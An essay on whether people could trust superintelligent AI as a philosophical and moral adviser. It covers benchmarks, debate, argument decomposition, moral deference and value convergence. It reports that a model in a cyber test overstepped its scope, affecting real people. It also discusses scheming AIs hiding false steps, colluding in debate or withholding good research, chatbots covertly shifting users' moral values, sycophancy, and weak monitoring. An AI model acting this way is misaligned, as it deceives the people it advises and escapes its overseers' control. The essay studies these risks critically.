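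Dai doubted that the assistant would recognise the philosophical problems. Most people never notice anything puzzling about how to make decisions or what counts as evidence, and there may be philosophical problems that nobody has identified yet. He also imagined someone whose AI receives an offer from another AI to merge and share control. The offer includes arguments that the terms are fair. Her AI can't tell whether she would accept them on reflection, so it asks her. It warns her that every second she spends deciding weakens her bargaining position. It also advises her not to read the arguments, because a superintelligence wrote them and they might manipulate her.

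The answer was that she could deal with many such questions in advance, while training her AI, as long as it could learn to apply what she told it. If it couldn't, every other design would probably leave her under the same time pressure.

Deference may well be enough to keep people in control, but it is little use for a long reflection, where the AI is supposed to do the philosophy. If the AI defers on every hard question, citizens still have to do that work themselves.

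The same difficulty affects a related plan to build AI trustworthy enough to replace human researchers, and then ask it what humanity should do about still more powerful AI. Supporters think this might take five to ten years after AI reaches human level, and want the US government to stop anyone from building wildly superintelligent AI for a while. A critic agreed that AI that does what its users intend would improve humanity's chances, but argued that the users would want to tell it to solve philosophy and couldn't, because they are not good at checking its work. They would be stuck with the AI they had until someone more reckless built a stronger one.

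Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, worries less than Dai about ability. He expects that AI which is better than people at everything will be better at philosophy too. He thinks it will be harder to get AI to do philosophy in the way that people would endorse on reflection. For example, there may be no single correct way to extend people's current moral practices to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may still want AI to extend them in *their* way, even if they can't say exactly what that is. A superintelligent AI could know what their way is and still reason differently. The citizen would have trouble telling this apart from a lack of ability, since either could produce the same bad argument.

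### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Utilitarianism is the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, and nobody can check an AI's answer about whether it is true. But Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) point out in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that people who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree about the quality of an argument. They might agree, for example, that an objection about infinite amounts of well-being is nearly irrelevant if a defender of utilitarianism has limited the theory to finite cases.

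They used this idea to build a test called LMCA. It now has 560 short texts that defend a position and 1,461 arguments against them that experts have rated by hand. Models rate the same arguments. Epoch AI reports a model's score as 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings.

One of the texts is a supposed counterexample to the principle that facts alone never imply a moral conclusion. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall. The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone could accept it and still think that Bertie should stay single. Claude Opus 4, an older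 model, rated the objection 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness.

A better objection is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this objection between 0.95 and 1.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues published in August 2026 (*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). A test of consistency and a test of decision theory make up 20% each. A model that guesses at random scores 0. Because experts disagree, even ideal ratings would score only about 85 on LMCA, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 20 + 20). The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimated that models would start to reach LMCA's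 ceiling in about a year.

This steady rise is evidence against the simplest version of Dai's worry, in which AI gets better at everything else without getting better at philosophy. But at three companies, the model that did best on many other benchmarks was not the company's best on this index. In the earlier and smaller version of LMCA, Cooper and colleagues also found that letting models reason before they answered usually didn't improve their ratings. Such reasoning had brought rapid progress in mathematics and programming. If it helps much less with philosophy, running an AI for the equivalent of centuries may also help less with philosophy.

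A high score mostly shows agreement with a few people. Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments herself, and colleagues also rated some. Even if her ratings are excellent, an AI that noticed a flaw all the experts missed would lose marks for it. The test therefore can't show that an AI is a better judge than the experts, which is what the citizen would most want to know about a superintelligent adviser. It is still useful for today's models, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, used it to assess Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

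### A record on questions that get answers

The citizen could begin with questions whose answers she will learn later. If an AI makes thousands of forecasts, and about 70% of the events it called 70% likely happen, she has some reason to trust its next forecast. Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, for extending this to philosophy. People would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and others to simple theories. People would compare the AIs' results in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put the philosophical questions to whichever AI did best.

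The record would have to be long, because if a thousand AIs guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, about one will get all ten right by luck.

Even a long record may not carry over from one kind of question to another. The decision-theory part of the index has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, about situations such as dealing with copies of oneself. According to Epoch AI, an expert in decision theory wrote most of them. Claude Fable 5 got 98% right. Yet in the same round of testing, every model fell well short of the ceiling on LMCA. Someone who had seen only the decision-theory results would have overestimated these models' judgement in the rest of philosophy. Cooper and colleagues also cite METR's finding from early 2026 that AI agents had significantly worse judgement than human experts, though they were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify.

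People can't yet check an AI's predictions about the distant future, but they can grade it on similar predictions about next year. Carlsmith argues that ethics has no such test, because no later event reveals whether a moral judgment was correct. An AI might predict changes in moral opinion very well, but if it correctly forecast that most people in 2060 would refuse to eat meat, that would not show that they were right to refuse.

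### Debate

In a debate, one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person decides who won. Developers train both AIs to win. The person may not be able to find the one bad step in a 50-step argument, but the opposing AI can look for it and point it out, and then the person only has to judge that step. This works if exposing a false claim is easier than making it convincing.

In the Aunt Dahlia example, an AI might have attacked the first premise, and its objection would have persuaded Opus 4 despite being a bad one. Researchers found a similar weakness when they had language models propose definitions of concepts, look for counterexamples and repair the definitions. An AI judge accepted about twice as many counterexamples as human experts did. Further rounds made the definitions longer but no more accurate.

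Both of these judges were AIs, and a careful human judge would have caught some of what they missed. But people have weaknesses too, and an AI that trains by winning debates in front of them will learn those weaknesses. Carlsmith describes an AI that can predict how a person's answer to a question will change depending on how the AI presents it. Even an AI that wanted to avoid manipulating the person would have to choose one way to present the question. Two AIs that both wanted to win would choose whatever worked, so the one with the worse argument could win by being more persuasive.

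They might also tell her what she likes to hear. Cooper and colleagues warn that a more capable model can have worse judgement if its developers trained it more heavily to please users. If the judge came from the bliss faction, both debaters might assume that bliss is the main good and argue only about how to produce more of it, leaving unquestioned the belief that most needed questioning.

### Splitting the argument up

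People could also divide a problem into pieces small enough to check. Suppose reviewers examine each step of the 50-step argument separately and correct nine out of ten mistakes. Each step is then 99.9% reliable, and the chance that the whole argument is sound rises from 60% to about 95%. If they correct only half, it rises to 78%.

People could not review all these pieces themselves, just as they could not read all the reports. Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate even a short argument, so AI would have to do most of the reviewing.

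People can also miss mistakes when they check the pieces of an argument separately. If one reviewer sees only Aunt Dahlia's first premise and another sees only the second, each may report that it states a fact, and the argument passes. Someone has to read the two together to notice the trick. In a longer argument, "happiness" might mean pleasure in step 3 and satisfaction with life in step 40, and every step could look fine to the person checking it.

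Cooper and colleagues found it hard to split even the rating of a single objection into parts. They scored how central a point is to a text separately from how successfully the objection attacks it. But it was often unclear which score should reflect a given weakness, so they recommend using only the product of the two scores.

Carlsmith doubts that AI assistance could help average online gig workers evaluate new research in string theory. Citizens might find a new moral theory just as hard to evaluate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe a related danger for AI that does safety research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Much of this research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to supervise, so an AI could produce a convincing assessment that a dangerous system is safe, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. A philosophical report that an AI assembled from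 thousands of such tasks could be convincing and wrong for the same reason.

People can check whether an AI's answers are consistent without knowing which are correct. If an AI gives a 40% chance that creating happy people makes the world better, it contradicts itself by giving a 50% chance that this is true *and* that governments should encourage it. Models wrote the nearly 14,000 constraints of this sort in the index's consistency test, but only the 567 that the researchers approved count towards the score. The best models were still well below the ceiling in August. Inconsistency shows that an AI is wrong somewhere, but an AI that reasoned perfectly from a false starting point could be consistent and still wrong about everything.

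Once AI is better at philosophy than any person, it could grade its successors. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that human philosophers grade the first AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the philosophers like their conclusions. The best of those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if graders can recognise better philosophy than they could write themselves. People often can. Many readers can see that Derek Parfit was a great philosopher without being able to write like him.

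But each generation of graders could pass on its own quirks. If every generation kept 95% of what the human philosophers were looking for, only about 60% would remain after ten generations. The philosophers could check the first generation themselves but would have to trust the later ones.

### Agreement between AIs

Several separately built AIs could answer the same question. Suppose five of them each have an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent. If a citizen starts out thinking yes and no are equally likely, and all five AIs agree, she can be 99.9% sure that they are right.

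Now suppose that on one question in ten, something in their training misleads all five in the same way. When all five agree, they are right only about 75% of the time. A single AI is right 72% of the time, so she gains almost nothing by asking the other four.

Ethics probably has many such questions, because different companies' models learn from much of the same writing. If someone had trained five models on what educated Greeks wrote in Aristotle's time, all five might well have defended slavery. Cooper and colleagues add that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. If every company trains its models to avoid the same offensive conclusions, the citizen learns little from the models' agreement about those conclusions.

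Shulman's plan would help somewhat, because AIs that reason in different ways should make different mistakes. But they could still share false beliefs from the same texts. Bentham's Bulldog also allows that philosophical skill might lead to several different views, so an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian could be equally good philosophers and never agree. The citizen would then learn that the question is hard without learning how to answer it.

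Carlsmith suggests a more practical approach, in which people begin with research they can check and use it to improve the methods of checking. For example, researchers could plant known mistakes in philosophical arguments and count how many they catch with each method. This would give them a measured success rate instead of a guess like "nine out of ten". The rate would probably overstate how well the methods work on mistakes that nobody has thought of. But this approach seems the most promising, because researchers could study part of the problem with ordinary experiments.

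### Would people control the AI?

An AI might also be scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of its own. It would need only one false step among the 50, and could choose to put it where reviewers were least likely to look. Two scheming debaters could agree to let the false answer win. Carlsmith adds that a scheming AI might deliberately hold back good research, so people might never see its best work even if they could tell good work from bad.

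Current models sometimes go well beyond what people have asked of them. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately gave it internet access, and it ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

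Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and some similar incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. The alignment problems were a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning. Motivated reasoning would be particularly bad in an adviser on ethics, because an AI that can talk itself into breaking the rules of a test may also be able to talk itself into a convenient moral theory.

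Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out that the company's previous rating was "very low". One of the company's checks on whether people can trust Claude was to have Claude itself review the assessment.

In October, METR staff reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have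 detected a higher risk. They also came to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so a fuller inspection might have been more or less reassuring.

Their main reason for thinking the risk low would not apply to superintelligent AI, because its capabilities would not be limited in this way. People would need either good evidence that such an AI was aligned or safeguards that would work against an AI much cleverer than they are. According to METR, Anthropic did not have strong enough evidence of alignment even for 2026 models.

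Outsiders may not get to see the evidence even when it exists. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. If a company with secrets like these built the AI that advised humanity, the citizen would have to accept arguments she couldn't follow because an evaluator had judged the AI trustworthy, and she couldn't see the evidence for that judgment.

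## Can questions of value be answered on someone's behalf?

Suppose the evaluators could publish everything, and the citizen had good reason to think that the AI was honest and reasoned well. Her society asks it whether to create a trillion digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers, and send them to other stars. The bliss faction is in favor, because such minds could be extremely happy. Others think manufacturing people in bulk would be monstrous. An adviser could answer some parts of this question much more easily than others.

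### Facts, means and ultimate values

Some parts of these questions are factual. People would need to know how many minds the available energy could run, whether the minds would feel anything, and whether they would be happy or only say they were. Asking the minds might not help. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, points out that people could design digital minds never to complain, and even to enjoy kinds of servitude that might still be bad.

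Other parts are questions of means. If the citizen has decided that the minds should be happy and free to quit their work, somebody has to find designs and laws that would achieve this.

That leaves questions of ultimate value. Is it good to create a happy being who would otherwise never have existed? Is servitude wrong if the servants really enjoy it? People could know every fact about the minds involved and still disagree.

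Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, sorts ways of relying on a moral adviser along similar lines. He imagines an app that answers moral questions as easily as a map app gives directions. Someone who asks it whether to eat meat may only be relying on its knowledge of which animals can suffer, and Howell sees little wrong with that. Someone else may need help weighing values she already has, like a believer who values both honesty and honouring her parents, and asks a priest whether to lie to them about how well they raised her. Howell finds this somewhat troubling, especially if she can't tell which of her values produced the answer. He is most troubled when a person adopts an entirely new value because the adviser holds it.

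An answer about facts may be useless without an answer about values. Suppose the AI reports that the minds have a 90% chance of being happy and a 10% chance of being miserable, and everyone accepts this. If a miserable life is exactly as bad as a happy life is good, each mind adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of a happy life on average. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) tentatively gives bads such as suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. With a weight of 4, each mind still adds 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. With a weight of 10, it adds 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the society should not go ahead. So the project could be good or bad within one philosopher's range of estimates. If creating happy beings has no value, only the risk of misery counts.

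People may also mistake a question of value for one of fact. Whether the minds would be happy depends partly on whether happiness means pleasure, getting what one wants, or something else. An adviser that picked a definition without mentioning it would settle part of the dispute between the factions. It could avoid this by reporting the result under each definition.

### What would the AI be finding out?

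According to moral realism, there is a truth about whether to create the minds, and it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The same answer would therefore be correct for everyone, even if the whole society rejected it. The AI would look for this answer much as it would try to solve an open problem in mathematics. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that the truth, if there is one, would strike most people as very weird.

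Others think that what is good depends on a person's idealised values, which are what she would value after reasoning well with full information. On this view the AI would be making a prediction about the citizen, and might predict her better than she could herself. But its answer would apply only to her, and her neighbour might need a different one. The AI would also need to know what counts as reasoning well. When a simple theory conflicts with a strong feeling about a particular case, somebody has to choose how much weight each gets. If no choice is objectively correct, the AI needs hers before it can start. (Philosophers also dispute whether idealised values have any authority over the actual person.)

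A third possibility is that nothing fixes the answer in advance. The citizen might come to favour the project after ten years of living among digital minds, or to oppose it after ten years among its critics, without making a mistake either way. Then there is no single conclusion for the AI to discover. It could tell her where each path leads, but choosing one would mean making the decision for her.

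MacAskill says that people can usually translate between moral realism and rival views. Where a realist talks about the correct moral view, someone who rejects realism can talk about the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. This works well for deciding what to research, but a society needs only one good investigation if realism is true. If idealised values are what count, it may need one for every citizen, and then some way to combine the results.

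### Taking a moral view on trust

Many philosophers think there is something wrong with simply taking the AI's word on a moral question, even if there is a moral truth and the AI knows it. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) describes someone who wonders whether she may eat meat. She can trust a friend who tells her that animals suffer, and she can talk the question through, but it seems odd for her to accept that eating meat is wrong merely because the friend says so.

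*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* recounts how Sarah McGrath, who wrote *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), later argued that the oddness of moral deference is a problem for moral realists. People defer to chemists about chemistry. If there are moral facts that are just as hard to discover, some people presumably know more of them than others, and relying on those people should seem just as normal. It doesn't, which is some evidence that ethics is not like chemistry.

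Hills has a different explanation, which she set out in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and restated in her later survey. Someone who accepts a moral claim on trust may gain knowledge, but she doesn't gain understanding. To understand why something is wrong, a person has to be able to:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong
2. explain it in her own words
3. work out that it is wrong from the reasons
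4. do the same in similar cases, where the reasons are slightly different
5. give the right reasons when told that it is wrong
6. give the right reasons in similar cases too

People mostly learn such abilities by practice, as they learn to swim. Suppose the AI tells the citizen that creating the trillion minds would be wrong, and she believes it. The next week, the bliss faction proposes a million minds that can quit whenever they like. If she doesn't know what was wrong with the first plan, she can't tell whether the second has the same flaw.

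Hills also thinks that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper who gives the correct change out of self-interest does the right thing but deserves no moral credit for it. Hills would say much the same of a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him it was right. Julia Markovits disagrees, arguing that moral advice can give a person a good reason to act, just as a doctor's advice gives a patient a good reason to take a medicine.

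Howell is more concerned with character. A person who learns from an app that she should help the poor may feel no urge to help them, and her new belief may have no connection to anything else she thinks. He argues that doubts about the adviser's honesty can't explain why moral deference seems odd, because it still seems odd when a person defers to herself. If someone with amnesia learned that he used to think abortion was wrong, it would be strange for him to readopt the belief for that reason alone. Howell thinks it would be just as strange to adopt a view because one will hold it in the future. This raises a difficulty for using an AI to report a person's idealised values, since the AI would be telling her what she *would* think.

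Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, argues that people sometimes have a duty to defer. Other things being equal, a person must minimise her risk of doing wrong, so when an expert is more likely to be right than she is, following the expert can be morally required and even admirable. In *Moral Deference*, a version of the same paper, he still accepts that there is something fishy about deferring. His explanation is roughly that moral emotions respond to particular things, such as a creature's pain, and someone who relies on an expert may be responding only to the fact that an act is "wrong".

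Hills does not think deference is always a mistake either. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even when he can't see why. Hills agrees that people with badly flawed judgement may do better to take someone's word.

A superintelligent adviser could put everyone in Peter's position. Suppose the citizen would answer 70% of questions like this one correctly, and the AI 95%. Relying on her own judgement instead of the AI's would raise her risk of supporting a terrible wrong from 5% to 30%. A very wise adviser would also remove one possible source of the unease about moral deference. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces that unease to cases in which people defer to someone no better placed to judge than they are, and this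 AI would be much better placed.

But Hills's objection becomes harder to answer. A friend who is slightly wiser than the citizen can usually explain their reasons to her. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE, and the citizen might understand the AI's reasons about as well as the priest would understand that explanation. As advisers get wiser, the citizen gains more accuracy by deferring to them but may understand less of what she has accepted.

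For a decision this large, Enoch's argument seems stronger. Hills and Howell worry about what deferring does to the citizen, but the digital minds would suffer if she decided wrongly. It would be strange to risk a trillion miserable lives for the sake of her moral development. Howell concedes that the risk of acting wrongly might almost always outweigh the value of working out moral questions for oneself.

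This is a better reason to obey a warning than to accept a recommendation to go ahead. If the society wrongly holds off, it can create the minds later, but it can't undo a trillion miserable lives. Enoch's duty also applies only when other things are equal. If waiting does little harm, the citizens can spend a few years learning to understand the AI's reasons before acting on them. In the meantime, the citizen could vote against the project on the AI's advice without deciding for herself whether it was wrong.

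### How people take moral advice from AI

In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral adviser". A person would tell it her moral principles, and it would gather the facts and work out which option fits them best. The adviser would therefore mostly answer questions of fact and means. Supporters expect such advisers to be more consistent and impartial than people, according to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*. Critics reply that people's values keep changing with experience and culture, so an adviser should question its users as Socrates did and leave the verdict to them. A Socratic adviser would help people develop the abilities Hills describes, but it would take longer.

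Experiments with existing chatbots show some of what could go wrong. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) analysed answers from 1,269 people about whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five others. Each person first read advice for or against pushing, with or without an argument. Some learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a "moral advisor". When ChatGPT gave an argument, 70% of those it advised to push thought pushing was right, compared with 27% of those it advised not to. Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%.

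The arguments made no detectable difference, though readers would have needed them for understanding. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma. Readers rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower than the human-sounding adviser's (2.79 against 3.19 out of 6 when both gave arguments), but its advice influenced them about as much. The May 2023 experiment used answers ChatGPT gave in 2022, so it is better evidence about how people take advice than about current models.

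People who had money at stake behaved differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others got no advice. The study included 572 people, counting the human advisers. On average, those who talked to the AI gave £25.80, those who talked to a person gave £28.30, and those who got no advice gave £30.40. These differences could easily be due to chance.

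They nevertheless found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It approved of the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the same model directly what to do with the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts, but the sums it suggested to participants averaged only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. A member of the bliss faction who consulted such an adviser might hear a better-argued version of what she already believed.

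A chatbot can also change people's moral judgements when someone instructs it to. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts from 1 to 9 and then discuss them with chatbots. For half of the acts, the chatbot secretly argued for leniency if the person's rating was above 5, and for strictness if it was below. High ratings fell on average from 7.48 to 6.98, and to 6.81 two weeks later. Low ratings, which only 26 people in the analysis had given, rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. People found this chatbot no more convincing than one that avoided moral topics.

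People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, and the chatbot was also pushing ratings towards the middle. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this tendency as the explanation. But their chatbot was set up to persuade people, so the experiment shows what a dishonest adviser could do, not what a neutral one would do.

People may not want an adviser that always agrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended what the person's values seemed to favour, and appealed to those values. Another recommended the same thing for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite. People chose the third adviser 40% of the time, against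 31% and 29% for the others. But the researchers inferred what each person would favour from a questionnaire, so some people may have chosen the third adviser because they agreed with its recommendation.

Park and colleagues then described new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job candidates. People rejected all three advisers 12% of the time when they only had to consult one, 27% when it would draft a message for them, and 38% when it would act for them. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 people likewise preferred using AI to check that others follow moral rules over using it to make moral decisions. Among those asked about decisions, 52% cited the emotion, subjectivity or complexity of moral situations.

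People resist moral advice from an AI partly because of its source. In a field study of military decisions, *Robots in the moral loop*, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." *A moral Turing test* reports that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who had actually written them. The citizen might reject good advice because it came from an AI, or accept bad advice out of relief at having any. None of these advisers was far wiser than the people it advised, but greater wisdom would not automatically fix either problem.

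### Would well-advised people agree?

If everyone with excellent advice ended up with the same values, it would matter much less whose reflection a society relied on. MacAskill has been surprised by how many people expect something like this. According to Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, some of them, including people who doubt that there are moral truths, think a near-best future would have a good chance even if one person ruled the world.

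There are some good arguments that questions of value can be answered on someone's behalf. Many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia because they expect different consequences. Others come from mistakes that people would admit if someone pointed them out. AI could help a lot with both. The remaining disagreements might persist only because human brains are bad at philosophy. Nick Bostrom compared the greatest philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs", barely able to do philosophy at all. Anyone who has a truly good experience may also be able to tell that it is good, in which case very different minds could learn the same thing from it. And if people knew that everyone else reasoned as well as they did, they might give their own intuitions little weight and accept the average view.

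Moorhouse and MacAskill think widespread agreement is unlikely. Most of the things people agree are good today, such as health, are useful for almost any goal. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about people getting what they want will both want to cure malaria. With much better technology, the first might aim for a state of pure bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second would see little value in it.

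Pressure may also explain much of the agreement that already exists. In 1890, while the US government was trying to end polygamy among Mormons, the president of their church announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Past moral progress is not much more reassuring, because victims of slavery and discrimination campaigned for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and neither could digital minds that people had designed not to complain.

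Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is that people would have to agree on many details. Suppose two people both conclude that all that matters is creating as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. If there is no moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to make all the same choices.

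How much this matters depends on the question. These two people would both still vote to create the trillion minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill's question requires much closer agreement, because they ask whether humanity will achieve at least half the value of the best feasible future, and they think very few futures are that good.

They also compare reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but if they walk 100 miles they could end up very far apart. *Better Futures* includes a simple model of this, in which each person's views take a random walk across a flat surface. Suppose each step has length 1 and is equally likely to go in any direction. The average squared distance from the start then grows by 1 with each step, so after *n* steps a person is typically √*n* from where she started. Two people who walk independently have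 taken 2*n* steps between them, so they are typically √(2*n*) apart, which is √2 (about 1.41) times as far as each is from the start.

If each step in the model is a year of reflection, people who begin with identical views are about 14 units apart after a century and 141 after 10,000 years. The distance depends on how much they have reflected, so fast copies that did 10,000 years of thinking in four weeks would be 141 units apart by the end. The model would apply equally to two copies of one person who reflected separately.

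It assumes that the steps are independent and that nothing pulls people towards any particular view. Both assumptions matter a great deal:

| How two people reflect | Typical distance apart after 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random steps | 14 | 141 |
| Nine in every ten steps the same for both | 4.5 | 45 |
| Independent random steps, but before each one they lose a tenth of their distance from a common point | 3.2 | 3.2 |

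If people read the same arguments or consulted the same AI, some of their views would change in the same way, so they would drift apart more slowly, though they might also share mistakes. A constant pull towards one view would have a much bigger effect, because people would eventually stop drifting apart, even if each change in their views was still mostly chance. That pull could come from moral truth, if good arguments tend to lead towards it. It could also come from social pressure or an especially catchy ideology, so agreement alone wouldn't show that people had found the truth.

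Moorhouse and MacAskill offer the model as an illustration, not based on data. Its assumption of random steps with no pull is close to assuming that people won't converge. Still, those who expect convergence need to explain where the pull would come from. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that shared human nature is strong enough. They think a strong enough pull, if there is one, would come from the world or the arguments themselves, and would probably affect aliens and AIs too. They therefore find it less plausible that humans would agree with each other but not with aliens or AIs.

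People who disagree can still strike a deal, like the compromise MacAskill suggested in 2018. Moorhouse and MacAskill now think such trade is the most likely way to reach a very good future. It works best when the sides want different things, as when environmentalists care mostly about the Earth and the bliss faction would be content with distant galaxies. Trade is harder when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. It can also go badly wrong if a group threatens to create something others hate unless they give it what it wants.

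The trillion digital minds would be a difficult case. A citizen who thinks it wrong to manufacture contented servants would object to them even if they lived in another galaxy. She might accept a smaller number, with a legal right to stop working, in return for the bliss faction's support on another issue. But she would first have to decide how bad each version of the plan would be.

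## Could a person be copied and run faster, and what would the copy be owed?

The citizen might prefer to work out for herself how bad each version of the plan would be. She doesn't have a thousand years to spend on it, but a fast copy of her might. The most literal way to make one is emulation, which uses a computer to reproduce the workings of a particular brain.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. If a friend asked the model about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would either remember it or say that it didn't. The distinction comes from a roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008, when whole-brain emulation was still largely theoretical.

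### From a brain to a running copy

The first step is to preserve the brain and scan it. Technicians would fix the brain's structure in place with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Or they could swell small blocks of tissue in a gel until an ordinary microscope can make out the connections between cells. Both methods destroy the brain, but scanners that work on living people blur hundreds of thousands of cells together. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post written with Claude's help, argues that physics may rule out anything much better, because no known signal could carry that much information out of a living brain without damaging it.

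This rules out the simplest version of the plan. The citizen can't go about her life for four weeks while a fast emulation of her thinks, because making the emulation would kill her, at least biologically. She would first have to become an emulation living at normal speed, then make fast copies of herself.

The largest piece of human brain anyone has scanned in enough detail is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that finishing one brain in ten years at present speeds would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. With the gel method, about 16,000 faster microscopes could do the job in a year for perhaps $4 billion, according to the forum post's more optimistic estimate. The numbers are rough, though. One appendix, which Claude mostly wrote, gives the width of a 1 mm cube of tissue after roughly sixteenfold swelling as 16 cm, when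 it should be 16 mm.

The second step is to reconstruct the wiring as a diagram called a connectome. Software follows each nerve cell from slice to slice and marks the synapses, where cells pass signals to one another, and people correct its mistakes. In September 2026 an international team published the largest whole-brain connectome so far, covering the 166,700 neurons in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

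The experts who corrected the map of the cubic millimetre of human brain spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, the roughly 86 billion neurons in a whole brain would take them 300 billion hours, or 150 million working years, so AI would have to do nearly all of the work. That looks feasible, because the cost per neuron has already fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

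The third step is to model how the cells behave, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. Modellers need to know how strongly each synapse acts, how chemicals such as dopamine change what a cell does, and how connections strengthen or fade as the animal learns.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, tested what behavior wiring alone can produce. They turned a female fly's connectome into a network of simulated neurons, kept every setting from an earlier model, and did no training. In a simulated body, the network steered around walls and reached 95% of smell sources. When the researchers shuffled which cells each neuron connected to, without changing how many connections it had, the simulated fly reached 18%. So its ability to follow a smell depended heavily on which neurons were connected to which.

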